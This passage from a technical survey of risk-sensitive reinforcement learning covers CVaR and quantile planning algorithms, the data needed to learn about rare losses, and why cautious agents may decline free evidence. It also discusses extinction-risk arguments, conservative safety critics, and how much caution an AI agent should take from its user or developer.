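The flaw affects work on vehicle planning and the method that Rigter and colleagues tested on the six-round betting game. The results of that test stand, but the method is not guaranteed to find the plan with the best CVaR.

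Godbout and Durand (2025) studied this failure further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. They proved that the program's value for a plan is never below the plan's true CVaR, so any error makes the agent look safer than it is. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every starting level, whatever algorithm produces it. They advise training a separate policy for each level that users need, instead of training one policy and letting users set its caution afterwards, as researchers had hoped to do.

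### Following a target

A committed agent can follow a fixed target instead of a changing level. According to *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016), finding the best plan for a quantile means solving a series of ordinary problems in which the agent maximises the expected value of a target utility. In the plan-reversal example, the target is 20. If the agent misses the 100, the gamble reaches the target with probability 0.7 and the sure 10 never does, so the agent gambles. It no longer reverses its plan because, with the target fixed, it is maximising an expected utility.

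Bäuerle and Ott found a similar method for CVaR in 2011. The agent minimises the average amount by which its total return falls short of a target, and subtracts each reward from the target as it arrives. In the example, the target at the 20% level is again 20. The gamble falls short by 6 on average and the sure option by 10, so the agent gambles as planned. Hau and colleagues' counterexample doesn't affect this method.

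Tracking the target slows learning because the agent may have to experience the same situation many times with different amounts still to earn, and it finds out how well it did only at the end of a run. Lim and Malik therefore proposed learning one return distribution for each state and action, and using the target only to choose actions. This works if some plan with the best CVaR depends on the current state alone. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) objects that they did not prove their learning process converges, and that the process covers only CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) criticizes most policy gradient methods for CVaR, which improve a policy through small direct adjustments, for searching only among policies that depend on the current state alone. Such policies are not always good enough for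 static CVaR.

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extended the approach to static spectral measures, which mix CVaRs at different levels. The target becomes a function h that gives a utility to every total return. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep h fixed and find the policy with the highest mean of h, using the current state, the reward so far and the discount so far.
2. Take the return distribution of that policy and compute the h that fits it best.

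They proved that the measure never falls from one round to the next if the algorithm solves the first step exactly. The alternation can still get stuck on a policy that is not the best. In the plan-reversal example with CVaR at 15%, an agent with a target of 10 chooses the sure option. The 15% quantile is then 10, so the target does not change, although gambling would raise the CVaR from 10 to 12. For CVaR, a designer can try many targets because each is a single number, but searching through all possible functions h is much harder.

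Moghimi and Ku also show how a committed agent's attitude to risk changes during a run. Suppose the agent in the example gives equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 10%, which leads it to plan on the sure 10. If it gets the 100, it then plans like an agent that maximizes only the mean. If it misses the 100, it plans like an agent that gives a weight of 1/6 to the mean and 5/6 to CVaR at 50%. A supervisor could use such figures to check whether the agent's later choices still follow from the original setting.

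### Algorithms for quantiles

The method of Li and colleagues needs a known model of the environment. It works backwards from the last step and finds the best plan for every level in one pass, so a designer can compare those plans with the one that has the best mean and see whether caution makes any difference. They applied it to deciding when a patient should start HIV treatment. The calculation is manageable when rewards are whole numbers of limited size, but with arbitrary rewards the number of possible totals can grow exponentially, and the agent has to approximate.

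In 2016, Gilbert and Weng published what they believed was the first reinforcement learning algorithm for a quantile. It learns from a ranking of final outcomes, and they tested it on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2022), in *Quantile-Based Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, made a version for neural networks. It estimates the current policy's quantile with the simple up-and-down rule used in quantile regression, while more slowly changing the policy to make returns below that estimate less likely. They proved that it reaches the best policy under certain conditions, including that the return distribution has no jumps. The distributions in the examples above all have jumps. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) instead learns the values of the changing-level method without a model. Its convergence guarantee doesn't specify how long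 learning takes.

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, gave the first of two recent bounds on the cost of learning. Their agent keeps a set of plausible models, as UCRL2 does, and follows the plan with the highest quantile in any of them. Over T runs, the total shortfall in the quantile grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per run shrinks to zero. But the bound includes the factor

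(2/κ)^(H+1)

where H is the number of steps in a run and κ is the smallest jump in probability that the agent has to detect. With ten steps and κ = 0.1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁴, and the bound says nothing useful until after more than 10²⁸ runs. The paper also leaves open how to compute the optimistic plan efficiently.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, August 2026) removed the exponential dependence on the number of steps. Its agent averages the quantiles in a narrow band just below level τ, so that a small error in the agent's model changes the value only slightly. The band first covers every level from 0 to τ, which makes the initial objective CVaR, then slowly narrows towards the plain quantile. Apart from an initial learning period, the shortfall grows in proportion to H²√T/τ, with further factors for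 the number of states and actions.

The length of the initial period depends on ρ, the smallest gap between τ and any plan's probability of falling below the quantile. In the plan-reversal example, the gamble has a 6% chance of falling below 20 and τ is 10%, so ρ is 0.04 and the initial period lasts about ten runs. If the gamble failed with probability 0.495 instead of 0.3, ρ would be 0.001 and the period would last about 10⁴³ runs. The new method therefore avoids exponential growth with task length but introduces exponential growth as ρ shrinks.

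Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. The same paper proves that any learner will, in some environments, have a shortfall that grows at least in proportion to (H/ρ)√T. When a plan's risk is very close to the permitted level, a tiny error determines whether the quantile is high or low, as it did for the doctor who chose treatments by their 5% quantile. Even with a perfect model, calculating a quantile exactly can be intractable. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues proved that, even for one fixed plan in an environment with two states, the calculation is PP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a random computation succeeds more than half the time. Their experiment on when to sell an asset uses an approximate planner.

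### Why rare outcomes need so much data

An agent trained to improve the worst fraction α of its outcomes learns mainly from the runs that end there. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) gives the standard formula for improving a policy's CVaR from N runs. The formula sums over only the runs with returns at or below the α-quantile and divides by αN. 1,000 runs therefore provide about 50 useful examples at the 5% level and about five at the 0.5% level. To keep that number constant, N has to grow in proportion to 1/α.

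*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for agents that learn m equally spaced quantiles of a fixed policy's return. With n samples of every action in every state, the largest error in any quantile is proportional to √(m/n), under some regularity conditions and ignoring logarithmic factors. Reducing that error to ε therefore requires n proportional to m/ε². The lowest quantile is at level 1/(2m), so the agent needs 10 quantiles to reach the 5% level and 100 to reach 0.5%. Reaching a level ten times lower with the same error takes about ten times as much data, and halving the error at a given level takes four times as much.

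Suppose an agent knows that the risky action returns either 16 or −200 and estimates the probability of the loss from its trials. To estimate the CVaR at 5% with a standard error of 5, it needs about 14,600 trials. If the loss were ten times rarer and the agent used the 0.5% level, the CVaR would still be −70.4, but the agent would need about 149,000 trials. In both cases the data would contain nearly 300 losses. If each loss is a real catastrophe, the agent has to run those trials in a simulator.

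## What caution costs and who should set its level

Data about rare losses is hard to collect, so an agent should at least welcome evidence it can get without giving anything up. An agent that maximises expected utility always does, but a cautious one may prefer to avoid it. Caution can also make an agent favour outcomes its designer dreads, or fail to act when inaction is dangerous.

### Turning down free evidence

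I. J. Good published the standard theorem about free evidence in 1967, although Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits Janina Hosiasson with proving it first, in 1931. Suppose an agent can learn, before it acts, which of several mutually exclusive possibilities E is true, and will update its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Then

Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max EU(A)

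The left side is the agent's expected utility if it looks at the evidence before choosing an action A, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses without looking. An agent that looks can still take the action it would have taken without looking, and it switches only when the evidence gives another action a higher expected utility. If some possible finding would lead it to switch, the left side is strictly larger.

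The theorem holds only on average, because true evidence can mislead in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has a mean of 7, so the agent stays in. If the agent learns that there is no rain, the mean rises to 10 and it goes out. On a windy day it gets 6 instead of 8. Averaged over all three kinds of weather, though, checking for rain raises its utility from 8 to 9.33.

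Lara Buchak showed in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that a cautious agent can rationally decline such evidence. Suppose an agent that maximises risk-weighted expected utility (REU) with r(p) = p² must choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A fair coin has already landed. If it shows heads, the agent gets 10 whatever it chose, and if it shows tails, the agent gets the option it chose. The agent may look at the coin before choosing.

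1. If the agent doesn't look, the gamble leaves it with 0 a tenth of the time, 10 half of the time and 20 the rest of the time. That is worth 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = 9.7, so it takes the sure 10.
2. If it looks and sees tails, the gamble is worth 0.8² × 20 = 12.8, so it gambles.
3. Looking therefore gives the agent the same distribution as choosing the gamble blind, which is worth 9.7. The agent prefers not to look, and would pay up to 0.3 to avoid seeing the coin.

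Looking improves the result by 10 with probability 0.4 and worsens it by 10 with probability 0.1. This risk function weights the improvement at 0.16 and the loss at 0.19.

Every theory that violates the sure-thing principle shares this problem with Buchak's formula, provided that the agent foresees its later choices and does not bind itself. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) cite Peter Wakker's proof of this in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*. The agent that acted on the 10% quantile and reversed its plan, for example, would rather fix its choice before finding out whether it had missed the 100. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem also fails under plausible rules for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as those that consider a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

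As a fallback, Buchak suggested that declining evidence might serve an agent's goals and still be a failure in its role as an inquirer, whose aim is accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow reply that caution about accuracy also leads an agent to decline evidence. In their example, an agent is 65% confident of a claim, and free evidence will move its confidence to 70% or 60% with equal probability. They measure inaccuracy by the squared error divided by the larger of the agent's confidence in the claim and its confidence in the negation. (With the plain squared error, an agent with r(p) = p² would expect to do better with a confidence other than its own.) On this measure a perfect score is 0, and the risk-weighted value of the agent's accuracy is −0.455 if it ignores the evidence and −0.470 if it looks.

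Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that such cases exist for every smooth risk function that gives improvements less weight than their probability. They leave open whether this counts against Buchak's kind of caution or in favour of sometimes avoiding evidence. The evidence in these cases is weak, like the evidence from noisy alarms and quick inspections. A designer who wants a cautious agent to check its plans can make the checks compulsory or have the agent commit to a plan in advance. An agent with an exponential utility function needs neither, because Good's theorem applies to it.

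### When extinction is not the worst case

A rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes depends on someone ranking the outcomes, and the ranking can be surprising. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies risk-weighted expected utility (REU) to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that ensure a long and good future for humanity. He argues that a moderately risk-averse agent with the values of a classical utilitarian should prefer to make extinction more likely.

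The argument uses four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of happiness, and the worst suffering is as bad as the greatest happiness is good. The last column gives the weight of each future under r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
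| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but it has only about a fifth of the weight. Suppose a donation can raise or lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, with the probabilities of the other three futures adjusting in proportion. Lowering the probability of extinction adds about a billion units to the mean. Under the risk function, lowering it subtracts about 9 million units, and raising it adds about as much.

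This risk function is not extreme. An agent using it would trade an even chance of 100 or nothing for a sure 35. With Pettigrew's numbers, the conclusion holds for any exponent above about 1.41, which is well below the exponent of 2 in r(p) = p².

The invented values and probabilities matter more. With an exponent of 1.5, the recommendation reverses if the happy future is about three times as good as the miserable one is bad, or if the miserable future has a probability below about 1 in 24 million. With an exponent of 2, those thresholds are about 900 times and 1 in 100 million. Nobody can estimate the probability of a billion years of misery that precisely, so the calculation can't support a confident recommendation in either direction.

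Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion applies to people who are not risk-averse. In one example, eight hikers are roped together, and their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone who risks serious harm to others should give extra weight to the more risk-averse among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, even a bold donor should choose cautiously on their behalf. Pettigrew doesn't endorse extinction, and expects many readers to reject the utilitarian premises instead.

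Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) argue in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that the leader in the hiker case should turn back because the others have not consented to the danger. Consent also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk.

Future people create a further difficulty, since a choice can affect who exists and how cautious they are. Suppose a couple can have a child now or a different child later. The first would grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very good or a very bad life. The second would grow up bold and certainly have a satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk would favour the option they didn't choose. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, argues that no known way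 of combining risk attitudes gives acceptable results when the population varies while also respecting people's attitudes when the population is fixed. Pettigrew replies in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), describing the objection as a tension between total utilitarianism and Buchak's reasons for deferring to the cautious.

The most practical reply is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. In Pettigrew's model, the donation that hastens extinction cuts the probability of misery by about one in a trillion. A donation that moved the same probability from misery to the middling future would add about 15 million units instead of 9 million, because it would sacrifice none of the good outcomes. Hastening extinction might even make misery more likely, because voluntary extinction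 would need everyone to cooperate, and other routes, such as war or climate change, could leave survivors in a worse world.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that an REU maximiser can be averse to gaining a useful ability. For example, an agent might face two planets that will both become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias, worth −100 each, with probability 0.3. If the agent has r(p) = p², it rates this gamble as worse than extinction on both planets, which is worth 0. It can end civilisation on its own planet now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it end civilisation on the other planet too. Acting now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, so the agent prefers to act now, even though the technology would let it stop the whole gamble.

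These replies defeat the practical recommendation but not the structure of the argument. A designer might build an agent to avoid the worst case and assume that this means preventing extinction, but whether it does depends on the agent's values. If the agent ranks some futures in which humans survive below extinction, more caution can make it less interested in human survival.

### Safe defaults and the price of conservatism

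A cautious rule can only choose among the available actions, so it protects people only if at least one of them is safe. In the running example, the sure action is safe. If the only alternative to the risky action were instead a certain loss of 80, the same cautious agent would take the risky action, because its CVaR at the 5% level is −70.4. The result would be worse if the designer recorded that alternative as "do nothing" and mistakenly gave it a return of 0, because the agent would then do nothing and lose 80. A system that controls a power grid or a patient's breathing may have no safe way to pause.

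Public policy has the same problem, since precautions can also do harm. In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak proposes an alternative to the precautionary principle that puts more weight on a policy's worse consequences but keeps some on its better ones. It often leads to the same policies, but unlike a rule based only on the worst case, it takes account of the downsides of precautions.

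Chris Gaskett found in 2003 that extreme pessimism did reinforcement learners more harm than good. More recent work helps explain one way this can happen. Many safe-learning methods train a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm, such as collisions, an action will lead to. A conservative safety critic biases these predictions upward so that the agent doesn't underestimate danger. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues point out in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026) that this can make everything look dangerous, so the agent gets little guidance about how to act more safely.

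The Uncertain Safety Critic applies a larger upward bias to actions with more uncertain predictions. It estimates this uncertainty by measuring how much each recorded action would change the critic's parameters. It doubles the bias for actions whose predicted cost is above average. After each update, it also corrects the most uncertain predictions using similar actions with low uncertainty.

The table gives the average reward and cost per episode. The unconstrained agent has no safety critic. In the button tasks, a simulated car must press buttons among hazards, and in the goal task it must reach a target. In the arm task, a robot arm must reach a point, and in the running task, a robot must keep to a speed limit.

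| Task (reward / cost) | Unconstrained | Safety critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, harder version | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Buttons, easier version | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| Buttons, harder version | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| Robot arm | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
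| Running | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues summarise the result as about 40% fewer safety violations with competitive or higher reward. That figure fits the two button tasks, where violations fell by 37% and 39% relative to the unconstrained agent. Violations fell by only 6% in the goal task. They fell by 99% in the running task, but the agent lost a third of the reward. The ordinary safety critic had the fewest violations on the harder button task, but it lost two thirds of the reward. Many of the differences between the critics are small compared with the variation in the results.

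The maps of predicted danger reveal more about the cause. In the harder goal task, the conservative critic's error in the direction and steepness of the danger was more than three times the ordinary critic's, while the uncertain critic's was 83% lower than the ordinary critic's. Part of the loss from conservatism therefore comes from applying it everywhere, and a designer can avoid that part without accepting more danger. The rest is a trade-off with safety, as the running task shows.

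### Matching the user

Someone has to decide how much return to give up for safety. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whether an AI agent should take its attitude to risk from its user. Their *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* is a set of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI.

The paper illustrates the question with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both think restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B. Both also know they have an even chance of getting a table at A and are certain of one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not book correctly for both. If Kate's risk function is r(p) = p², her assistant should try A only if A is more than four times as good as B.

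The papers compare two models. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude to risk that its developer has fixed or tightly limited, and users choose it for the results it gives. Human professions include examples of both. A client and a personal assistant can agree on how the assistant should act, whereas lawyers must also follow standards set by their profession.

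The case for the proxy model is that decisions affecting only the user may have no correct level of caution. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, but they differ widely in how much, and a user may object to a gamble even if it pays off. The reply from consent also supports this model. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh generally see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except for legal proxies and elected representatives. An AI agent with authority to act for its user is close to a proxy.

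However, a user's attitude to risk is hard to measure. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that hypothetical choices between lotteries poorly predict what people do, and that different ways of asking give inconsistent answers. Actual behaviour is a more valid guide, and people's general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their lottery choices. Because this information is coarse, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that sorting users into a few ready-made risk classes may work better than training an agent to copy each user, much as a financial adviser offers cautious, balanced and adventurous portfolios.

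Setting a language model's level of caution is also imprecise. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small models a 13-question test used by financial planners, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. One version of Llama scored 25.6 with neutral instructions, 14.7 when told to be cautious and 42.2 when told to be aggressive. A small DeepSeek model moved less, scoring 24.9, 21.5 and 31.4 under the same three instructions. Instructions moved the models' choices in the intended direction but not to a precise level, and showing the models examples of the desired choices gave unstable results. Further training on choices generated by a target utility function worked best.

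Wang and colleagues propose that developers survey the user or company to find the target risk attitude. If the survey consists of hypothetical lotteries, training could precisely match the agent to an attitude that the user reports but doesn't act on.

### Limits on behalf of everyone else

A user can accept a risk to their own savings, but not to a stranger's safety. Developers also have a stake, because a reckless agent hurts their reputation and exposes them to legal claims. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe duties of care to both users and society. If neither the user nor the developer foresaw what an agent would do, it may be unclear who is responsible for any harm it causes.

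Risks that look small to each user can also add up. Suppose each of ten million users accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that their agent will seriously injure a bystander. Each user's choice may be reasonable by their own standard, but together their agents would cause about 100 serious injuries a year on average. If the agents share a flaw, many of these injuries could happen at once. No individual user's setting reflects this total, so a developer or regulator has to limit it.

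Society or the developer could fix an outer limit and let the user choose within it. Suppose the losses in the running example fall on other people, and a developer rules out any action whose CVaR at the 5% level is below −50. No user's agent can then take the risky action, whose CVaR is −70.4. A cautious user's agent can still take the sure action, and a bold user's agent can take the long shot, which returns 0 at worst. A limit on CVaR works better here than a limit on the probability of a loss, which would ignore the size of the loss. The developer again needs a safe default for cases where every action breaks the limit.

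The limit need not apply equally to everything the agent is unsure about. Cohen suggests making an agent pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether it is lying. This concentrates caution as the Uncertain Safety Critic does, except that people decide where the caution goes instead of a measure of uncertainty. It makes the agent more useful but weakens the guarantee. The agent has no special protection against a danger that its designers left off the list, whereas Cohen and Hutter's original agent could avoid dangers that nobody had described. A developer also has a commercial reason to keep the list short, which is an argument for giving outsiders a say in which questions it must include, especially where the people at risk are not the agent's users.
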